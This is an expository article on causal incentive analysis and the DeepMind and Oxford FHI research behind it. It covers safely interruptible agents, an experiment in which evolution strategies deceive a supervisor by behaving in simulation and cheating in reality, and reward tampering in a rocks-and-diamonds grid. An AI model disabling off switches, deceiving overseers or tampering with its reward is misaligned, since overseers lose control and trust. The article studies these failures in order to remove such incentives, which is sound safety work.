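# Causal incentive analysis at Oxford and DeepMind, before and after the Future of Humanity Institute closed

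## Causal influence diagrams and the two institutions

Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of an AI system and its surroundings to work out what the system has reason to learn, respond to or influence. The diagram is a causal graph, in which points stand for quantities in the world and arrows for the effect of one quantity on another. Special points mark the system's choices and the score it is meant to maximise. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, developed the theory together from 2019. Its main uses are in AI safety and fairness. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) ask, for instance, whether a recommender system scored on clicks would gain by shifting its users' opinions, and whether a program that predicts students' grades would come to depend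 on their race.

The research continued after FHI closed on 16 April 2024. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Richens, Jonathan* lists two papers that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of DeepMind co-wrote with colleagues for ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), from Copenhagen and the UK's Cooperative AI Foundation, used the same family of graphs in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* to work out when several agents count as a single agent. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) also draws on the joint theory, for economic modelling.

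One explanation is joint authorship. If a company employs one author of a paper and a university supports the other, one can carry on if the other loses their post. That is plausible, but it depends on how much of the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to a notice on the FHI website, Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which produced much of the theory, in late 2020. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talks with Everitt at FHI in 2019 as a starting point. Yet the thesis is in statistics, and *Agent Incentives* lists Carey's affiliation as "University of Oxford", with no mention of the institute.

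### An institute and a company laboratory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. According to its closing statement, FHI brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study large questions about humanity's future, and its organisational home was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg (2024) counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years and around 40 staff at the peak, just before the pandemic. His *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* is an insider's history that he describes as neither unbiased nor complete. AI became a central subject around 2011. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the risks of advanced AI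 to a wide public.

DeepMind was a new company when one of its founders, Demis Hassabis, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011. Google bought it in 2014. It became famous for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More recently, it has organised its work around Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that some researchers think this is displacing the open-ended science that drew them there. Nolan also reports that in August 2026 Hassabis announced he would give up daily control and become chairman.

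DeepMind had far more money than FHI. Its UK wage bill rose from £105 million in 2016 to £400 million in 2018, according to eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018). ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* puts many of its leading researchers' salaries at £1 million a year or more. FHI's largest grant, £13.3 million from the American funder Open Philanthropy in 2018, would have covered about twelve days of DeepMind's UK wage bill that year.

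FHI could not spend all of it either. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and its hiring freeze from 2020. Even before the freeze, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them, and senior appointments of people from disciplines other than philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". This made FHI an awkward home for a project based on statistics and computer science. DeepMind could hire statisticians and computer scientists directly, though it now has trouble keeping them. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that about twelve researchers and engineers joined DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026.

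Researchers had more freedom to publish at Oxford than at DeepMind. FHI's researchers felt some early pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, but unlike Google's researchers, they had no products to protect. Dave and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, describe a review of Google papers on "sensitive topics" and a senior manager who told researchers writing about content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their report concerns Google research in general, but recommender systems are also a standard example in causal incentive analysis. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind's managers had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. These restrictions may have affected causal incentive analysis less, because theorems about incentives give competitors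 little help in building a model.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A directed causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. It contains no loops, so no variable can be its own cause. The conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines A as a cause of B if changing A from outside would also change B. An arrow from A to B marks a direct cause, meaning that changing A would still change B if every other variable in the model were held fixed.

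The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave such interference a notation, the do-operator. Carey explains it with a garden. A sprinkler runs half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler runs and 0.1 when it does not, and the graph has a single arrow, from sprinkler to grass. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is probably running:

P(sprinkler on | grass healthy) = 0.9

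Someone who lays healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler:

P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) = 0.5

To compute the effect of an intervention, one cuts every arrow into the chosen variable, sets its value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Intervening on the grass cuts the arrow into it, so the state of the grass is no longer evidence about the sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on cuts no arrow that affects the result, so the grass is healthy with probability 0.9, the same as when the sprinkler is merely observed to be on.

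A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the sprinkler ran and the grass is healthy. Would it have been healthy had the sprinkler stayed off? Answering this requires a structural causal model, because the probabilities attached to a graph are not enough. In such a model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and a background variable that accounts for all the randomness. The calculation updates the background variables using the known facts, intervenes to turn the sprinkler off, and runs the equations again.

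The choice of equations affects the answers to counterfactual questions. In one hypothetical garden, 90% of lawns thrive only with the sprinkler on and 10% only with it off. In another, 80% need the sprinkler, 10% thrive regardless and 10% never thrive. In both gardens, 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off, so no experiment that waters some lawns and leaves others dry can distinguish the two. But a healthy, watered lawn in the first garden would certainly have failed without water, while one in the second would have had a one-in-nine chance of surviving. The theory of incentives relies on such counterfactual quantities at several points, though Carey notes that some statisticians object to them because they rest on assumptions that no experiment can test.

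The last tool, d-separation, is a test for whether learning one variable could tell us anything about another, given what we already know. It follows every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows as it goes, and checks whether something blocks the path. There are two rules:

- Where a path runs through a chain (rain → wet road → accident) or a common cause (umbrellas ← rain → wet road), knowing the middle variable blocks it. Once we know that it is raining, the sight of umbrellas tells us nothing more about the road.
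- Where two arrows meet (rain → healthy grass ← sprinkler), the path starts out blocked, and knowing the middle variable, or one of its effects, opens it. Rain and the sprinkler may have nothing to do with each other, but if the grass is healthy and the sprinkler was off, rain becomes more likely.

If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and neither carries information about the other, whatever the probabilities are. Researchers can therefore draw conclusions from a graph before they know the probabilities.

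### Adding decisions and utilities

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and the utilities it maximises. By convention, circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses. A decision node has no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule that gives its decision for each possible observation. The policy turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, from which one can calculate the policy's expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

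Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make good decisions. Carey credits Miller and colleagues (1976) and Howard and Matheson (1984). The diagrams showed the effects of a decision, but they did not in general support interventions on the other variables. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid introduced a fully causal version, in which every variable except the decisions has an equation. Everitt and colleagues adopted Dawid's model in *Agent Incentives*, calling it a structural causal influence model (SCIM). They used it to predict what a machine-learning system will do when training optimises it for a given objective, rather than to advise a decision-maker.

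A small example shows how the parts fit together. Someone is about to go out and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.3. Carrying the umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 10, and the umbrella always keeps its owner dry. The diagram has a circle for rain, a square for the umbrella and a diamond for utility, with arrows from rain to utility and from umbrella to utility. No arrow enters the square, because the person knows nothing about today's weather. The two options give:

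- take the umbrella: −1
- leave it at home: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

The best policy is to take it, with an expected utility of −1. Now add a circle for a perfect weather forecast, with an arrow from rain to forecast and another from forecast to umbrella. The best policy takes the umbrella only when the forecast is rain:

0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.3

The difference, 0.7, is the value of information of the forecast. Control over the weather would be worth more, because a person who could stop the rain would leave the umbrella at home and lose nothing, a gain of 1 over the original −1. But no arrow runs from the umbrella to the rain, so this person's decision can't affect the rain.

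The graph alone shows that the forecast could be useful, because even when we know the decision, a path remains open from the forecast back to the rain and on to utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the working group, contrast such a forecast with the arrival of the morning newspaper. A person could base the umbrella decision on whether the paper came, but once we know the forecast and the decision, every path from the newspaper to utility is blocked. The newspaper's arrival is therefore of no use in making the decision, whatever the price of umbrellas or the chance of rain.

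The forecast's value depends on the probabilities and losses involved. A forecast that is right 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, has a value of 0.36. At 75% the value falls to zero. The chance of rain after a forecast of dry weather is then still 12.5%, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 1.25, which is more than the loss from carrying it, and it is best to carry it every day. The diagram has the same arrows in both cases. A graph can rule out an incentive, but when it leaves one possible, we still have to calculate whether the incentive exists.

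### What "incentive" means

In this literature, an incentive is a property of optimal policies in a modelled environment, rather than a payment or other inducement as in ordinary speech. The umbrella carrier has an incentive to respond to the perfect forecast because every policy that reaches −0.3 depends on it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes mechanisms to build into AI assistants, calls the causal approach "descriptive" because it starts from a given causal graph and works out which incentives are already there. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* that the approach starts there because talk of incentives becomes precise only relative to an environment with a specific causal structure.

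An analyst can apply the definition without understanding how a neural network works internally, or before anyone has trained one. But a real system may fall well short of the optimal policy, and then it need not behave as the analysis predicts. Carey suggests that the concepts suit AI systems better than people, because developers train AI systems on explicit objectives, while human behaviour matches such objectives only loosely.

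The other weak point is that the graph may be wrong. In the grade-prediction example from *Agent Incentives*, the program has no incentive to use a student's gender, but only because gender has no effect on grades in the graph. At a university where gender did affect grades, an analyst who used the same graph would miss the program's incentive to discriminate.

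## Interruptible agents and the first diagrams, from 2016

Researchers at DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote a paper together nearly three years before the theory of incentives had its diagrams. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, studied what happens when people repeatedly stop a machine that is still learning. Armstrong held the Alexander Tamas fellowship at FHI and also listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley as an affiliation. FHI announced that Oxford academics were "teaming up with DeepMind to make artificial intelligence safer".

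### The robot and the rain

The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and shift towards the actions that bring more reward over time. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job then brings 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody meant the interruptions to teach it anything. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable its off switch. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to bias the learning too.

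Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, rather than as an event in its environment. They write π for the policy the agent has learned and π-INT for the one it follows when interrupted, which might tell it to stand still. A function I gives the probability that the present situation calls for an interruption, and a number θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. At each step the agent follows the mixture

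θ · I · π-INT + (1 − θ · I) · π

The limit θ has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stop at the same spot never learns what lies beyond it. It then rises towards 1 as the agent learns. In practice, keeping θ below 1 means that the stop button sometimes fails. Orseau and Armstrong prove their results for schedules including θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. Under that schedule, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. They leave open whether θ could rise faster.

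Suppose that at some moment the interruptions stop for good. An agent is safely interruptible if the gap in expected reward between following the policy it has learned and following the best possible policy from that point shrinks to zero as learning continues. This must hold for every choice of I and π-INT, given some suitable schedule for θ. Such an agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often it has been interrupted before.

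### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard algorithms give different results. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, they move one entry in the table towards a target. The target is the reward r just received plus the value of the next state s′, which a discount factor γ reduces because it lies in the future:

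- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action in the next state, even if an operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the forced action, so interruptions lower its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an environment with two states. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second, where it can keep earning 1 unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Rewards lose half their value with each step of delay. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move.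 Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa so that its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whatever the operator makes it do. They call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible.

The proofs for these algorithms assume that the environment is finite, that every state is reachable from every other, so the agent can recover from any mistake, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. To show that the idea does not depend on such simple settings, Orseau and Armstrong consider an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, this agent is also safely interruptible, but only in the weaker sense that the gap vanishes on average over time. No one could build it, because its calculations are uncomputable, but it is still a counterexample to the argument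 that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown to avoid losing reward.

An agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to disable its off switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and it won't prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that shuts down every night at 2 a.m. and should leave its work in good order first. They suggest this case may need a completely different solution.

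### When someone else changes the action

Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether algorithms that search directly for a high-scoring policy, without a table of values, could easily be made safely interruptible. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out how one such algorithm behaves without being adapted for safe interruption. Eric Langlois was at DeepMind and the University of Toronto.

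Langlois and Everitt start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They add a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. In the ordinary model, this is just the policy's probability of choosing a. The new function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent many things besides an off switch, such as a worn-out motor or a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it proceed.

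An agent can resist changes to its actions in two ways. It can steer towards states where the changes constrain it less, for instance by hiding from its overseer. Langlois and Everitt call this tendency an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering a change in the present step, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Q-learning has neither incentive. P does not appear in its equations, so it converges to the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep those that score well, have both incentives.

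Sarsa comes in two versions. Virtual Sarsa has the same update as Safe Sarsa and behaves like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions the agent actually carries out. It accounts for future changes but ignores the one affecting its current action, so it has only the state incentive. When its equations have a solution, it converges to that solution, but sometimes they have none.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small environment where the reward function contains a flaw. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. They also used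 two environments that a DeepMind team had published in 2017. In one, the agent can disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it can drink a bottle of whisky, which earns a small reward but makes its later moves erratic.

| Algorithm | Behaviour under supervision | Reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to cheat, gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
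| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, tries to cheat, gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and cheats there | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves in simulation, cheats in reality | 3 | Yes | No |

The supervision results were the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. Evolution strategies got the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa got the least, but Langlois and Everitt suggest that they are arguably preferable because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward function is wrong. However, these two algorithms ignore changes to their actions, which keeps them from disabling the off switch but also leads them to drink the whisky. A designer can correct this only by deciding in advance which changes the algorithm should treat as part of its environment.

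Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. The DeepMind team had supposed that Q-learning ignored them because it is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. The experiments also overturned this explanation, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores interruptions too.

Langlois and Everitt classified these objectives with causal influence diagrams, which Orseau and Armstrong did not have in 2016. The diagrams show the function P as a chance variable and the policy as the decision. For evolution strategies, arrows run from P to both the policy and the actions. For Q-learning, Langlois and Everitt deleted the arrows from P to the actions, although P still affects the actions in the real environment. The diagram represents the problem the algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the one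 it faces. An analyst who drew only the real environment would predict that Q-learning disables the off switch.

### The first diagrams, February 2019

The diagrams came from DeepMind, where Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg released *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* on 28 February 2019. They asked which variables an agent making a single decision would like to observe before deciding, and which it would like to influence. Earlier work on reward tampering and shutdown had often relied on philosophical argument or on a mathematical model built for one problem, and the four researchers wanted a single method that needed only a graph.

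Their main example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program cannot observe. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, calculated by multiplying the steps by 0.8 metres.

The agent has an observation incentive for a variable if the variable has positive value of information, as the perfect forecast did in the umbrella example. The graphical criterion applies to variables that the decision does not affect. Such a variable meets the criterion if a path stays open from it to some utility that the decision does affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Physical activity meets the criterion, and so does the step count, because it carries information about activity. The distance estimate does not,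 because it adds no information beyond the step count.

Several earlier researchers had proved that such a criterion is sound, meaning that a variable that fails it is never worth observing. Everitt and colleagues also proved that it is complete, meaning that for any variable that passes, some probabilities and utilities consistent with the graph make observing it worthwhile.

An intervention incentive exists if changing how a variable behaves would raise the best expected utility, so that the variable has positive value of control. To test for one, an analyst first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the first criterion. The incentive is possible if a directed path then leads from the variable to a utility. This can happen for two reasons:

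- **Control.** More physical activity would improve fitness directly, by a path that does not pass through the decision.
- **Better information.** Better software in the tracker would make the step count more accurate, and so improve the recommendation.

There can be an incentive to observe something without an incentive to influence it. Dirty gym clothes, for example, are worth observing because they are evidence of exercise that the tracker may have missed, but dirtying someone's clothes does not make them fitter.

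The approach can also distinguish between organisations that use the same data for different purposes. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities where gender affects admission only through an applicant's choice of department. One uses that choice to fill each department with the right number of students. The other secretly wants a gender-biased student body and uses the choice as a proxy for gender. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university has an observation incentive for gender. Outsiders may not know a university's real objective, but the developers of a machine-learning system at least know what they trained it to maximise.

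The paper's other application starts from an idea of Armstrong's. If people ask a trusted program whether a company will go bankrupt, and reward it for being right, a prediction of bankruptcy could frighten investors and cause the bankruptcy. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer to the state of the world and on to the reward, so the program has an incentive to influence events. Armstrong proposed in 2017 to toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, which removes the arrows into the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world, and the program earns its reward later if the answer matches what happened. The program therefore never has both an incentive to influence events and a way to do it.

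A graph can suggest an incentive that the actual probabilities rule out, as with the 75% forecast in the umbrella example. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it might be rare. They expected a result for incentives similar to the one for ordinary causal graphs, where two variables connected by an open path are dependent under almost every choice of probabilities. But the umbrella forecast has no value at any accuracy from 50% to 79%, which is too wide a range to be a rare coincidence.

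### Safety proposals as diagrams, June 2019

Four months later, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues used the diagrams in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) to compare proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at a wide range of mental tasks. As before, they were all at DeepMind. One of their thirteen diagrams shows debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and only the winner receives a reward. The reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the winning answer is not guaranteed to be true. Another shows a proposal by Eric Drexler of FHI, in which many narrow AI services pass their outputs to one another.

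The comparison between reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning shows best what the diagrams add. Both are ways for an agent to learn what a person wants when nobody can write it down as a reward function. In reward modelling, the person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, perhaps by rating it, and a learned model turns the feedback into rewards:

- feedback = G(past states and actions, the person's preferences)
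- reward = M(present state, past feedback)

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the agent act in the same environment and share the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward function is, so the agent has to infer it by watching what the person does:

- reward = R(present state, the person's preferences)

The agent learns from the person's behaviour in both cases. In reward modelling, the person's preferences affect the reward only through their feedback, which the agent's actions also affect. In the cooperative version, an arrow runs directly from preferences to reward, and the person's actions change the next state of the world rather than how the agent is scored.

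Suppose a household robot pushes the mess into a cupboard, and its owner, seeing a clean floor, rates the work highly. Under reward modelling, the good rating raises the robot's later rewards, so it can gain from fooling the owner. Under the cooperative scheme, the reward depends on the actual state of the flat and on what the owner wants. If the owner dislikes hidden mess, the robot loses reward by hiding it, even if nobody opens the cupboard. However, the robot never sees its reward, and may still be unsure at the end how well it has done. It also has to infer the owner's wishes correctly from behaviour, and the diagram does not guarantee that it will.

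These conclusions depend on what the analyst includes in the diagram. The simplest diagram of reinforcement learning has no node for the reward function, so it cannot show an incentive to alter that function. Everitt and colleagues drew a second version that includes the reward function as a changeable part of the world, and this version shows the incentive. Everitt and Marcus Hutter devoted a separate paper to this problem that August.

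### The Oxford collaboration

The first paper on causal influence diagrams predates the Oxford collaboration. Its acknowledgements list Armstrong and James Fox, who later worked with Carey, for discussions or comments, but not Carey. In his thesis, Carey recalls talks with Everitt in 2019, without giving a month, about Pearl's causal models and how they "might speak to problems in AI safety". Everitt and his DeepMind colleagues had already applied causal diagrams to AI safety by the end of February that year, so the talks better explain how Carey joined the work than how it began. Carey also thanks Bostrom for a place at Oxford before his doctorate, and Open Philanthropy, the source of FHI's largest grant, for funding the doctorate.

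The first joint paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, January 2020), criticised the definitions that two of its co-authors, Everitt and Legg, had helped to write a year earlier. Under those definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program cannot cause it. A pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair still has an observation incentive for altitude. Such incentives describe what an agent would find useful, but may not affect what it does.

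Carey and colleagues replaced the earlier incentives with ones that the agent can act on. Their example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Illness among the students affects attendance, so the lecturer would like to prevent it, or at least know about it. But the decision cannot affect illness, and the lecturer cannot find out about it before deciding. Illness therefore has both of the old incentives but neither of the new ones. Attendance has a control incentive, because a path runs from the decision through attendance to the test results. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive, because the lecturer knows it and has reason to take it into account.

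A response incentive is counterfactual because it concerns how the decision would have differed if a variable had taken another value. To define it, Carey and colleagues introduced the structural causal influence model, which *Agent Incentives* later used too.

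## Reward tampering as a causal problem, from 2019

Reward tampering happens when an agent raises its reward by changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing its task. In a 1954 experiment, rats given a button that stimulated their brain's pleasure centre pressed it so often that they forgot to eat and sleep. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) used causal influence diagrams to show when a machine would have an incentive to do something similar, and how its designers could remove that incentive. Most of the remedies they analysed already existed, but it was often unclear what each one guaranteed and under what assumptions.

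Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna wrote the paper while working at DeepMind, and Everitt and Hutter were also affiliated with the Australian National University. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed the paper among the Causal Incentives Working Group's first four results, although none of the authors was at FHI and the first version appeared more than a year before the group existed. Two of the remedies build on work by Stuart Armstrong of FHI, and the authors thank him and Ryan Carey, also of FHI, for their suggestions. The philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted a heavily revised version in 2021.

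### The program and its inputs

A reward function is usually a computer program that takes in information about the world and returns a number. An agent can tamper with either part:

- **The program.** A robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write an update of its own that always awards the maximum. Manipulating the people whose feedback trains the program also counts.
- **The inputs.** A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

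Specification gaming is a related problem, in which an agent exploits a badly designed reward function without altering it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. Experiments on language models often measure gaming and tampering together as "reward hacking".

In the diagram for tampering with the program, S₂ is the state of the world after the agent's first action A₁, R₂ is the reward it then receives, and Θ₂ is the reward function in force at that moment. The reward depends on both the state and the function:

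R₂ = R(S₂; Θ₂)

Two paths therefore lead from the action to the reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designers intended the agent to use the path through S₂, because they care about the state of the world. The path through Θ₂ can give a standard agent, one that maximises the total reward it receives, a reason to tamper. In the terms the Oxford and DeepMind researchers later adopted, the reward function may have an instrumental control incentive. But an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state would gain nothing by changing it.

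### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent can push one diamond and two rocks. At every step it receives

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so the intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with these reversed. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both weights. Each weight also has a square where the agent can flip that weight itself.

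A wall beside the starting square leaves the agent two ways out, across the user's square or around it. A standard agent will set both weights to +1. Its quickest way to do so is to accept the user's correction and then undo half of it:

| Move | Agent's position | Diamond weight | Rock weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | User's square | +1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | On the way to the rock-weight square | +1 | −1 |
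| 4 | Rock-weight square | +1 | +1 |

The agent then pushes everything into the goal area and from then on receives 1 + 2 = 3 at every step. Under the intended weights, the same arrangement is worth 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that did the task as intended would receive only 1.

### Keeping the current reward function

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At step 1, it would value a future state S₃ at R(S₃; Θ₁), even if the reward function has changed by then. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the rewards the agent is trying to maximise. The agent cannot tamper with Θ₁ either, because Θ₁ was in place before it acted. In the grid, it gains nothing by flipping the diamond weight, because it still judges its plan by Θ₁, which gives −1 for a diamond in the goal area.

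The cost is that the agent may work against itself. If the user corrects the weights halfway through, the agent will have pushed rocks into the goal area and will have to clear them out again. An agent that plans for such changes still has a reason to interfere with its reward function, because one path remains:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

If its reward function were changed, the agent would act differently next and reach a state that it currently rates lower. It therefore has a reason to protect its reward function from correction, as Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 about AI systems in general.

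The alternative is an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function, choosing each action as if the present function would also govern all its later actions. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, so the agent has no reason to influence the reward function. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agents ignore interruptions in the same way. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may also naturally ignore changes to its reward function.

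| Agent | Route | Pushes into the goal area | Reward received per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | User's square, then rock-weight square | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for changes | Around the user | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Across the user's square | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that ignores changes succeeds partly because of where the user stands on the map. It sets out to collect rocks, and its shortest route to the square below the nearer rock crosses the user's square and takes five moves, while going around would take seven. If the user had stood out of the way, the agent would have had no reason to find out that its weights were wrong. An agent that plans for changes would be better when the reward function is already right and the main danger is that an accident will damage it.

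Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the function scores states of the world, not later versions of itself. The result for an agent that plans for changes further assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. If it did, the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

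### Learning the reward function from people

An agent could instead treat the reward function its designers intended as a fact to discover, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The diagram then replaces the changeable Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on with a single Θ*, the intended function, which the agent's actions cannot affect. The agent learns about Θ* from data the user provides. Every path from the data to the reward runs through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. In the grid, this agent goes straight to the user, trusts the correction and collects the diamond.

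However, the agent never observes Θ*, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes. The designers have to specify that relationship in advance. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative or go too far in seeking information, for example by interrogating the user by force.

With a counterfactual reward function, the designers can avoid specifying how to interpret the user. The agent works out which reward function people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and optimises that one. Its real actions do not affect which function that is. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have corrected the weights, so it collects the diamond. But it first has to learn how the user makes corrections, and it may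 ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. The method can also require a lot of computation.

Armstrong developed this idea at FHI. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with an example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing this if it is told instead to maximise what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. Armstrong's three co-authors, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, were at DeepMind, which helped to fund the work along with the Alexander Tamas programme on AI safety research, the Leverhulme Trust and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

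Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, but the child will accept whichever career the parent names as the right one. How far the child can manipulate the answer depends on the family:

- **The parents agree, but the child does not know on what.** Asking either parent reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable.
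- **The mother will say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it.** The child can get the easier career by asking the mother, so the process is riggable.
- **Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other.** The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child still has some influence, because if the parents would disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

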